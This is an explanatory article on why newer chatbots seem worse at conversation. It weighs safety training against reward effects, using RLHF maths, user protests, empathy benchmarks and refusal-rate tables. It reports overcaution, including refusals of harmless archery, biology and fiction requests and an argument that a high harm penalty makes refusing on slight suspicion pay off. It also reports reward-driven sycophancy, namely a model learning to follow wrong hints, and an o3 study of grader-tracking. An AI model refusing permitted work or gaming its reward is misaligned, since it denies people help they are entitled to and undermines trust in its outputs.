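# Why chatbots seem worse at conversation: the "alignment tax" explanation and the reward explanation

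## What are the two explanations, and how is a chatbot trained?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model that a company has trained to answer people in conversation. Companies replace these models every few months, and a new version usually scores higher than the old one on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. But many regular users say the newer versions are worse to talk to. Fortune (2026) described admirers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, who felt that the later GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength. *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained that the tone had become "corporate, repetitive, and robotic".

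OpenAI has admitted to some of this. At a developer town hall in January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He answered, "I think we just screwed that up." He said the company had put most of its effort into "intelligence, reasoning, coding, engineering, that kind of thing", as quoted in Futurism's *Regression to Mean*.

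A chatbot can score well on tests and still be poor at conversation. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that test scores can improve while the ability behind them remains uncertain. A mathematics test also does not measure whether a reply is pleasant to read. It is harder to explain why conversation would get worse rather than stay the same.

The popular explanation is that safety training restricts the model and makes it worse at conversation. People often call this loss the alignment tax. A rival explanation is that reinforcement learning often rewards something other than good conversation. In this stage of training, the model produces replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well.

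### From a text predictor to an assistant

Developers begin by training a network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads, which produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can write any number of characters, none of whom is yet the assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

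A base model can act as a rough assistant without further training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put fourteen invented conversations, totalling about 4,600 words, before the user's question, and the model replied in the style of the helpful speaker in them. To get a more dependable assistant, companies use post-training, which covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant.

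Post-training starts with imitation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that later chatbots followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to some 13,000 prompts, then trained the base model GPT-3 to reproduce them. Imitation teaches a model the format of question and answer, but it cannot teach which of two passable answers is better.

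For that the team collected comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. The team then fitted a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

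Here *x* is the prompt, *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, winner) − *r*(*x*, loser)) over all the pairs.

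*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes explicit that the formula is a modelling assumption. The assumption is strong because the formula reduces accuracy, warmth, length and politeness to one number per reply. The human choices used to fit that number are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models fitted to some contractors' choices predicted the other contractors' choices about 70% of the time. Only 8.4% of the prompts used to fit the reward model were chat, while nearly half were requests to generate a text.

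Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then puts the reward model to work. The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's probabilities towards replies that score well. In InstructGPT each round consisted of one prompt and one reply, so nothing that might have happened later in a conversation counted. The goal, in a simpler notation than that of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), is:

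$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \big[\text{average } r(x,y) \text{ when } \pi \text{ writes } y\big] - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The goal is to find the model π whose replies *y* earn the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to replies that the starting model would rarely write. The constant β sets how much the penalty counts relative to the score, so a higher β keeps the new model closer to the starting model.

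The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people like. It was trained on a limited range of replies, and an assistant that strays far outside that range can produce text that scores high but that nobody likes, which engineers call over-optimisation. In InstructGPT, the penalty was for moving away from the model that had already been trained by imitation, so it did nothing to restore any liveliness that imitation had removed.

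The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define a verifiable reward as one that comes from "a simple deterministic function instead of large models". The reward is usually all or nothing and depends on the outcome, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the method standard for reasoning models. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and RLVR as a way to raise performance where a program can check the answer. With RLVR, a correct solution gets the same reward whether its phrasing is curt or gracious.

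### Safety measures inside and outside the model

Some safety measures are part of this training process and change the model itself. Developers can include refusals among the examples the model learns to imitate, ask contractors which of two replies is less harmful, or add a term to the reward that lowers the score of dangerous answers.

Other measures don't change the model itself. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. Filters block certain messages to or from the model. Routing software passes a delicate message to a different model, sometimes in the middle of a chat, a practice mentioned in the title of another thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*. The guardrails that Fortune's interviewees blamed were meant to detect possible health concerns and to discourage the kind of attachment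 some people had formed to GPT-4o.

A user who gets a stiff answer cannot tell whether it came from the model's training or from something added afterwards, such as a system prompt or a router. A company can restore the old behaviour at once by removing a system prompt or a router, but a habit that came from training goes away only with more training. Someone who shows that a router spoiled a conversation has shown that a safety measure did harm, but not that safety training damaged the model.

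### From "alignment tax" to "lobotomised"

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on a forum where many alignment researchers write, defines the tax as what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, including time, computing power and performance.

Askell and colleagues gave an early way to measure the "alignment tax" in language assistants. They called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and they raised the concern that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". To check this, they tested each model with and without the fourteen invented conversations as a prompt. The prompt made small models worse at programming and the largest ones slightly better, so they headed the passage "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

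With InstructGPT, "alignment tax" came to mean, more specifically, lower scores on academic benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues used the term because the model did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation after RLHF. During training, their contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over harmlessness, so this standard example of the tax comes mainly from teaching a model to do what people ask, and probably has little to do with teaching it to refuse.

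*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post on a Substack about alignment, separates performance taxes from development costs and delays. If the unaligned model performs at level *Z* on some ability and the aligned one at a lower level *Z′*, the difference is the performance tax. This tax can also be measured in extra computing power. If the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to get back to *Z*, the tax is 100%. According to the post, the tax on RLHF is negative for everyday usability, because most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. That comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may add to the tax if they make a model refuse legitimate requests.

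*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and treats RLHF as proof that alignment can make models more capable. One commenter replied that the gain came from the helpfulness half of the training. He suspected the model would have been even more capable if the raters had been free to ignore harmlessness. Nobody in that exchange disputes that RLHF made models more useful, but they disagree about which part of it did. The argument over conversation involves the same disagreement.

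The phrase has become looser again in popular use. A guide for software developers, also titled *Alignment Tax*, applies it to ability lost when a company trains a model to be "helpful, safe, and on-brand", which includes marketing goals. Users prefer blunter words, such as "clamped" or "lobotomised". 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes customers who were angry about guardrails on their companion bots, and also about advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models.

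Both the wording and the comparison have changed. The researchers compared a model with and without alignment training, whereas a disappointed user compares this year's product with last year's. Those products differ in size, data, rewards, system prompt and much else besides safety.

The argument behind the slang is still a serious one. Safety training rewards caution, which in conversation takes the form of the hedges, disclaimers and advice to consult a professional that many complaints describe. Companies also have legal and commercial reasons to make chatbots too cautious, since a harmful reply is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a dull one. Some of the complaints also appeared soon after announced changes to safety features.

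### The reward explanation

The reward explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever tends to accompany a high score, including features that nobody meant to reward. For example, if raters tend to prefer long, well-organised answers, the model will use headings and bullet points even when replying to a remark about the weather.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, have put the idea into mathematics. Take any trait of a reply, such as flattery, and let *s* be the amount of it in a given reply. Let ω be the factor by which one step of training multiplies the probability of that reply. The change in the average level of the trait, *T*, is then

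$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait through natural selection. If the replies that gain probability are the more flattering ones, the covariance is positive and flattery spreads, whether or not the reward measures it. In a toy simulation with the reward held fixed, a trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A trait that no reply displayed could not spread, because this kind of training selects among things the model already does.

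They also tested this on a small but real language model, with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and was rewarded only for correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the final tests. Agreeing with the hint had often meant answering correctly, so training strengthened agreement. The experiment shows that training can produce a habit that the reward doesn't directly target, though copying hints in arithmetic is very different from being dull in conversation.

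The equation is an identity, so it doesn't favour either explanation. It holds whether the reward penalises dangerous answers or counts correct sums. If safe replies in training also tend to be stiff, stiffness will become more common in the same way.

Altman's explanation for GPT-5.2 loosely resembles this account. He said the writing suffered because the company spent its effort on reasoning and code. Neglect and a bad reward can produce the same prose, but they need different fixes, because more attention to writing will not help much if the score for writing favours the wrong things.

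### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts make different predictions in three situations.

1. **Safety training is absent and everything else stays the same.** If safety training is the clamp, warmth and range should return. If the other rewards are to blame, refusals should disappear while the bullet points, stock phrases and flattery remain. The natural test is a helpful-only model, which has had the usual post-training but no training to refuse. A base model will not do, because it lacks all the other stages as well.

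2. **The rewards change and safety measures stay the same.** The reward account predicts a change in manner, for better or worse depending on the new reward. The safety account predicts little change.

3. **The subject is harmless.** Damage from safety measures should gather around illness, sex, violence, law and distress. Damage from other rewards should turn up just as readily in a wedding toast or a chat about football.

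Researchers have already run something close to the second test, though on a different trait. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning. Its hypothesis was that keeping track of the grader, the program or model that gives the score, helps a model score well under almost any reward, so later versions should be more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader. Earlier work cited in the paper had found that the model reasoned more about the grader as the same run went on. The run included no safety training, so safety training can't explain that increase, but reasoning about a grader is very different from being bad at conversation.

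The prediction about harmless subjects is the weakest of the three, because caution may spread to them from sensitive ones. Marks and colleagues argue that training on a reply makes the assistant more like a character who would give it. A model that learns to be guarded about medicine could therefore become guarded about everything. *[Feedback] Emotional Safety Guardrails Are Destroying Trust* reports a similar loss of warmth "even in neutral, creative, or celebratory contexts", and blames the guardrails. So damage across all subjects would fit either explanation, but damage confined to sensitive subjects would be strong evidence for the safety explanation.

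The two explanations also overlap, because developers often use rewards to teach safety. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) is an example, as its title shows. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe a single process that reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and makes harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI use reinforcement learning to instil good conduct, but warn that it can also introduce misbehaviour.

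Safety is therefore better seen as part of the reward than as an alternative to it. One can picture the total reward as a sum of separate terms for what raters like, avoiding harm, correct answers and perhaps the approval of users. Each term affects how the chatbot replies as well as what it says. The open question is which of these terms make chatbots worse at conversation, and how much of the problem comes instead from the prompts, filters and routers outside the model.

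## What do users say has got worse, and what has been measured?

On 6 and 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o from most users. Protests began within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI responded within days by bringing GPT-4o back as an optional "legacy" model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August.

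The hashtag came back after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o in February, ending a reprieve of about half a year. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports that users in this second wave remembered GPT-4o as "warm" and called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

### What people complained about

For Lai's study, two researchers sorted the August posts into ten categories that could overlap. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the categories. The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post in a public campaign may exaggerate for effect.

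People who relied on GPT-4o for work described GPT-5 as less creative, less nuanced and unreliable on complex tasks. They also complained about its manner. One user, who did not care whether the new model was smarter, wrote, "A lot of smart people are assholes." People attached to GPT-4o as a companion wrote about losing someone in particular. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," said one user of the replacement, using the name they had given the chatbot.

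Some of the anger had little to do with how GPT-5 talked. Paying customers objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai searched the posts for words about lost choice and users' rights. Of the 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made a claim about rights, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts with little or no such language. Words of grief and friendship were about equally common in both groups. Thirty-one posts are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the result suggests that part of the protest was about OpenAI's decision and might have happened whatever the new model was like.

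Users also complained about chatbots' manner on platforms other than X. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes users on Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu who called GPT-5 "mechanical", "rigid" and "somewhat condescending", and who thought it followed the context of a conversation less well. It also notes that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable. Some of the praise and complaints may describe the same trait, since a reply that seems professional to someone drafting a contract can seem mechanical to someone describing a bad day.

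In 2026 more of the complaints were about the prose. Altman's admission about GPT-5.2 and the forum post about 5.5 Instant were both about this, and other users found GPT-5.2 preachy. Wordy, mannered prose is a different fault from coldness, and a company could easily fix one while making the other worse, for example by adding sympathetic sentences to every reply.

Vibesbench, an informal benchmark of chatbot conversation, describes some faults more precisely. One is treating a remark as a request for a memo. For example, a user might mention that the corner café has closed and get back a list, with headings, of reasons small restaurants fail. Another is writing for the wrong reader. A pastry chef might grumble about a batch of chocolate and get a beginner's explanation of tempering.

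The model may also end a conversation as if closing a support ticket. A user says that she finally finished a long novel, and the model congratulates her, sums up what she said and offers more help, which leaves her nothing to respond to. Finally, a model may deny recent events. A user mentions last week's election result, and the model, whose training text ended before the vote, tells him that the election has not taken place.

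All four faults can occur in conversations about harmless subjects. This is evidence against the safety explanation but doesn't rule it out, since caution may spread from sensitive subjects to harmless ones. In the election example, the model lacks the information because of when its training text ended, so either explanation could account only for whether it contradicts the user or accepts his claim. A list of faults doesn't give their frequencies, so it can't show that they are more common in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o.

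### How much did opinion change?

A study led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, measured the reaction on a larger scale. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) reports that his team analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to ChatGPT and to Replika, an AI companion app. The posts came from the 30 days before and the 30 days after a major change to each product. The changes were the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT and a February 2023 Replika update that abruptly removed erotic roleplay, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

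A language model classified the mood of each post and flagged mentions of loss, mental health and wanting the old version back. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community and from 13% to 38% in the Replika community, where it was above its earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days.

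According to Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak*, Replika users mostly expressed sadness, while ChatGPT users mostly expressed anger, irritation and surprise. Even so, some ChatGPT users wrote as if they had lost a person. Among posts expressing that kind of loss, about 15% in the ChatGPT community and 20% in the Replika community also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers based these figures on word counts and did not diagnose any users.

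The 13-point rise among ChatGPT users is good evidence that many of them disliked the change, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 was worse at conversation. Two-thirds of the posts were still not negative afterwards, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably heavier users than most. The launch also changed several things at once, including the model, the choice of models and the way ChatGPT assigned them, so a user who wrote only that ChatGPT had got worse could have meant any of these.

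The Replika case is easier to interpret because users lost a specific feature, which the company removed after a regulator's warning about safety. This safety measure clearly made the chatbot a worse companion for the users who complained, but losing a feature is different from the chatbot's ordinary conversation becoming stiff.

### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Counting complaints can't show whether the models changed, so Keeman and Keeman tested them directly. They compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models: o4-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before it answers, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. The scenarios included panic attacks, a recent bereavement, a user who tries to start a romance with the chatbot, and a 17-year-old who has been cutting themselves.

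Each scenario was a script of ten user messages, with the same wording for every model. The user disclosed a problem, pressed for advice, became more attached or more distressed, and finally moved towards a resolution. Each model went through each script five times, for a total of 210 conversations and 2,100 replies.

Another language model, following written rubrics, scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. It read the whole conversation up to that point, so it could consider warning signs that built up over several messages. The empathy rubric covered emotional attunement, validation and reflecting the user's feelings back. The crisis detection rubric covered noticing danger and responding suitably, and the advice safety rubric covered avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals.

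| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

If the models were equally empathetic, differences at least this large would still appear 11.5% of the time (p = 0.115), which is too often to conclude that the models differ. In the eight mental-health scenarios alone, the difference was significant and favoured the newer models, which scored 8.92 and 8.91 against GPT-4o's 8.80. In the companionship scenarios, which are closer to what the #keep4o users missed, the scores of 8.64, 8.65 and 8.73 did not differ significantly.

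Crisis detection changed much more, and the averages understate the change. In the self-harm scenario, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 in the second and third messages, while the teenager was disclosing the problem. GPT-5-mini's score never dropped below 7.8. In another scenario, where a lonely retired person gradually comes to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth message, and GPT-5-mini's barely changed.

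The newer models were less cautious when giving advice. In the panic-attack scenario, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64, because GPT-5-mini more readily gave advice that, under the rubric, only a professional should give. GPT-4o, which people remember as warm, more reliably told users to ask a doctor. This counts against a simple version of the popular explanation, in which each new model is more guarded than the one before.

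The crisis scores fit the popular explanation better. A model that points out a retired person's growing dependence scores higher on a clinician's rubric, but the person may feel rebuffed. Keeman and Keeman did not ask users how the replies felt, so their experiment can't show whether people heard this greater alertness as coldness.

### How far the empathy result goes

One weakness of the finding of equal empathy is that the system prompt told every model to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". Keeman and Keeman describe the experiment as a test of default behaviour, but a model that is cold by default may become warm when instructed to. The experiment therefore shows that the newer models can produce empathetic replies on request, but not that they do so in ChatGPT.

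The tests also used GPT-5-mini to represent the whole generation. The August protest was about GPT-5 and the later one came after GPT-5.2, and a small model can differ from larger models in the same generation in manner as well as ability. The tests ran through OpenAI's API, so they didn't include ChatGPT's own system prompt or its routing between models.

All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, and nearly every conversation scored close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The rubric can still detect a serious failure, but it is poor at distinguishing a good reply from a delightful one. The 70 conversations for each model also came from only 14 scripts, each run five times, which provides less evidence than 70 different situations would.

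Another limitation is the judge. Keeman and Keeman used EmpathyC, a scoring product from Keido Labs, which Michael Keeman founded. They disclose this, and they had no funding from OpenAI or any other developer of language models. But they collected no scores from human experts for comparison, and they cite earlier work in which apologetic phrasing could flip an automated judge's safety preferences by up to 98%. An automated judge might give a top score to sympathy that a person would recognise as formulaic.

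That matters because formulaic replies are one of the things people complain about. Opening every reply by validating the user's feelings satisfies the empathy rubric each time, but the user gets tired of it. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which people rated GPT-4's replies about 31% more empathetic than human-written ones, although GPT-4's replies relied on flattery, emojis and generic reassurance. None of the six scores measures humour, surprise, length, or whether the reply leaves the user with something to say.

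They attribute users' sense of loss to GPT-4o being less predictable than GPT-5-mini. People tend to remember the best moments of an experience and how it ended, and GPT-4o's wider range of replies would have included more that were strikingly attuned to the user. GPT-5-mini was steadier, so it had fewer such replies.

The scores give this idea only weak support. The spread stands out in crisis detection, where GPT-4o averaged 8.41 with a standard deviation of 2.26, compared with 1.03 for GPT-5-mini. The maximum score is 10, so no score can be more than 1.59 above that average, and a spread that wide has to come mostly from very bad scores. It is therefore evidence of lapses, but little evidence of memorable highs. For empathy the standard deviations were much closer, at 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini. The widest was o4-mini's, at 0.81, yet no protest movement formed around that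 model. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. That may be so, but then familiarity is part of the explanation, along with the quality of the replies.

### Do people prefer the old models when they can't see the names?

Hiding which model wrote a reply is one way to remove the effect of familiarity. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare two replies to the same prompt from unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula, on a scale where a 100-point lead means about a 64% chance of winning.

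Peter Gostev presented Arena's data on roughly 700 text models, going back to GPT-4, in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026). Arena's ratings have risen over time, as have scores on other tests. People who judge replies without knowing which model wrote them therefore tend to favour the newer models, the opposite of what the #keep4o posts would suggest.

The rise is an average over everything people type into the site, including code, mathematics and factual questions. A model's rating could rise because it got more of those right, even if its small talk got worse. Gostev's list of remaining weaknesses includes satisfying expert users and producing work whose quality is hard to specify. Conversation may present the same difficulty, since there is no agreed specification of what makes it good.

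Many users can sincerely prefer an old model even when a new one has a clear lead. If the new model leads by 100 points, the old one still wins about 360 of every 1,000 votes. When a company replaces the old model for everyone, the people who cast those 360 votes get something they like less. ChatGPT has so many users that even this minority is large enough to fill forums with complaints.

Arena voters also tend to miss faults that become noticeable only with repetition. A voter may like a neat summary and a friendly closing offer, but someone who talks to the same model every evening has read that offer several hundred times. The complaint about 5.5 Instant concerned repetition across conversations, which a voter comparing two isolated replies can't notice.

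By contrast, one experienced observer, the pseudonymous language-model writer nostalgebraist, has the impression that newer models are less repetitive. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, published in April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote that older chat models felt strikingly "mode-collapsed" beside Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, meaning that they gave nearly the same kind of reply again and again. The older replies seemed templated, with sentences and paragraphs of more uniform length, as if the writer were "merely going through the motions" of conversation. The newer models more often broke off and tried something else.

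These are one person's impressions, as the title makes clear, but they are a useful check on nostalgia. If the older models were more formulaic, then it is too simple to say that each round of training reduces variety. The post's main claim is that the new models' personalities have become less coherent as their range has grown. Someone who wants a brainstorming partner might welcome that trade, but someone attached enough to a chatbot to name it Rui would not. In Lai's sample, one user defended GPT-4o by saying it offered "continuity, trust, and healing".

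### Causes other than training

Some of the dissatisfaction would probably exist even if the new models were just as good at conversation. The most likely reason is attachment to a familiar voice, which gives users reason to dislike any replacement, even a better one. De Freitas's team also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main survey, active Replika users imagined losing their companion and, for comparison, a favourite app, a video-game character, a voice assistant, a car, a brand and a pet. Infobae reports that they expected to grieve more for the companion than for anything else except the pet.

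An MIT Media Lab paper, summarised on OpenAI's forum as *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, reports a similar finding. The paper analysed posts from five communities of people with AI companions, some of whom had lost access through a model update, a safety intervention or the closure of a service. Users' distress depended less on the technical change than on how they interpreted it. Many thought of the companion as separate from the company and the model that hosted it. They can believe the companion has survived an update that someone who identifies it with GPT-4o will experience as a death.

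Familiarity also affects how well people can use a model. Lai's professional users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and refining prompts for it. A prompt tuned to one model often works less well with another, so these users' results could get worse at first even if the new model was equally good. Complaints caused by this should fade over weeks as people adjust.

Attachment can't fully explain the complaints. It would lead people to miss whichever model they were used to, but it doesn't explain why complaints about one new model centre on coldness and complaints about another on unwieldy prose. It also doesn't explain Altman's admission. A fair test would have people talk for several weeks with an old and a new model without seeing their names. Neither source meets both conditions, because Arena hides the names but collects quick votes, and the Reddit study covers weeks of use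 by people who knew what had changed.

A changed system prompt is another possible cause, since editing it can make the same model terser, warmer or more formal without any new training. Keeman and Keeman gave all three models one short prompt of their own and found equal empathy. We would expect that result if the coldness came from ChatGPT's instructions, but also if the newer models were colder by default and the prompt's instruction to be warm hid the difference. Running the same scripts with no system prompt, and then with ChatGPT's, would help distinguish these explanations.

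Users may also have been judging a different model from the one they had in mind. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT began choosing among models automatically, without showing users which one it had chosen. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who suspected that it was sending all their questions to cheaper, less capable models. Their suspicion doesn't prove that it was, but two people who complained about "GPT-5" in August 2025 may have been talking to different models, and someone whose opinion of it changed overnight may have been switched from one model to another. A screenshot of a bad reply from that month is therefore weak evidence about any particular model's training unless the user can find out which model wrote it.

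## How can safety measures make a conversation worse?

The popular explanation is strongest where a company has described both a safety measure and its side effects. An early case is Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had added new filters, so users knew what had caused the change.

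Many users said their companion had become a different person. A rule about one subject can change how a whole character comes across, because a partner who changes the subject whenever the user is affectionate will seem distant in general, even if it talks about work or films the same way as before. Within months, Luka let people who had joined before February 2023 go back to the earlier version.

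### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot usually can't tell who is asking, so it has to go by the wording of the request. The rewards used in training can then make it refuse on slight suspicion. Suppose a model earns one point for answering a harmless request, loses *c* points for helping with a harmful one, and gets nothing for refusing. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, answering is worthwhile on average only when

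$$(1-p) - cp > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If *c* is 99, the model does best by refusing any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, so it would refuse a request even if 98 of every 100 people who made it meant no harm. These numbers are invented, but a company that fears one terrible answer more than many dull ones has reason to choose a high *c*.

The model also has to learn to recognize suspicious requests, and single words are an easy clue. If training examples often pair questions about targets, poisons or viruses with refusals, the model becomes more likely to refuse innocent questions that contain those words.

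OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, compares how the old and new versions responded to a request for help with trajectory calculations for a very long archery shot. The old version, GPT-5.2 Instant, offered to explain the physics but would not help anyone hit a real target, because that could make a weapon more effective. It suggested using made-up numbers or treating the question as part of a story. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and arrow, then calculated that an arrow leaving at 91 metres per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance. OpenAI admits that the older model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely and could seem "preachy".

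Filters outside the model make similar mistakes. In June 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking the model "What is protein?" set off a filter and switched the system to a less capable model. Anthropic had built the biology filters to stop people from using the model to develop weapons. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a fix that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in tests. It gave questions about lab results and symptoms as examples that would benefit. If the new filter still catches the dangerous requests, most of the earlier switches were unnecessary.

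Anthropic had also planned to secretly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced language models. It dropped the secrecy within days, after researchers protested, and now openly switches to a weaker model. The plan may have been motivated by commercial rivalry as well as safety, but it shows that users who suspect a hidden downgrade can be right.

Outright refusals of harmless questions are now rare in Claude models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them gives refusal rates for requests on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. Testers ran each version alone, and then with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on claude.ai.

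| Model | Refused a harmless request: model alone | Refused a harmless request: with system prompt | Gave no harmful help when asked: model alone | Gave no harmful help when asked: with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |

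The system prompt made every model refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, it added about three refusals per thousand harmless requests and prevented about 49 harmful replies per thousand harmful requests. The benefit was even larger in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the share that Fable 5.1 handled appropriately rose from 60% to 94%. Some of the over-refusal on claude.ai therefore comes from the system prompt rather than the model itself, and Anthropic has a strong reason to keep that prompt.

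Even a low rate of needless refusals can annoy a heavy user. If each sensitive request independently carried Sonnet 5's 1.54% risk, a user would have an even chance of at least one needless refusal after 45 requests, which a crime novelist could make in a week. The table also leaves out Anthropic's real-time filters, which still block some harmless uses. It counts only refusals to engage, so it misses responses that give a short sermon before answering the question.

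In July 2026, people complained that Claude both refused requests and lectured them. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes planning a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims. Sonnet 5 refused to help, even after he explained that it was fiction. When he tried the same prompts in a new conversation, the model helped without objecting. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can refuse a borderline request once and accept it the next time. Grush also met resistance on the origins of Zoroaster and even on financial planning.

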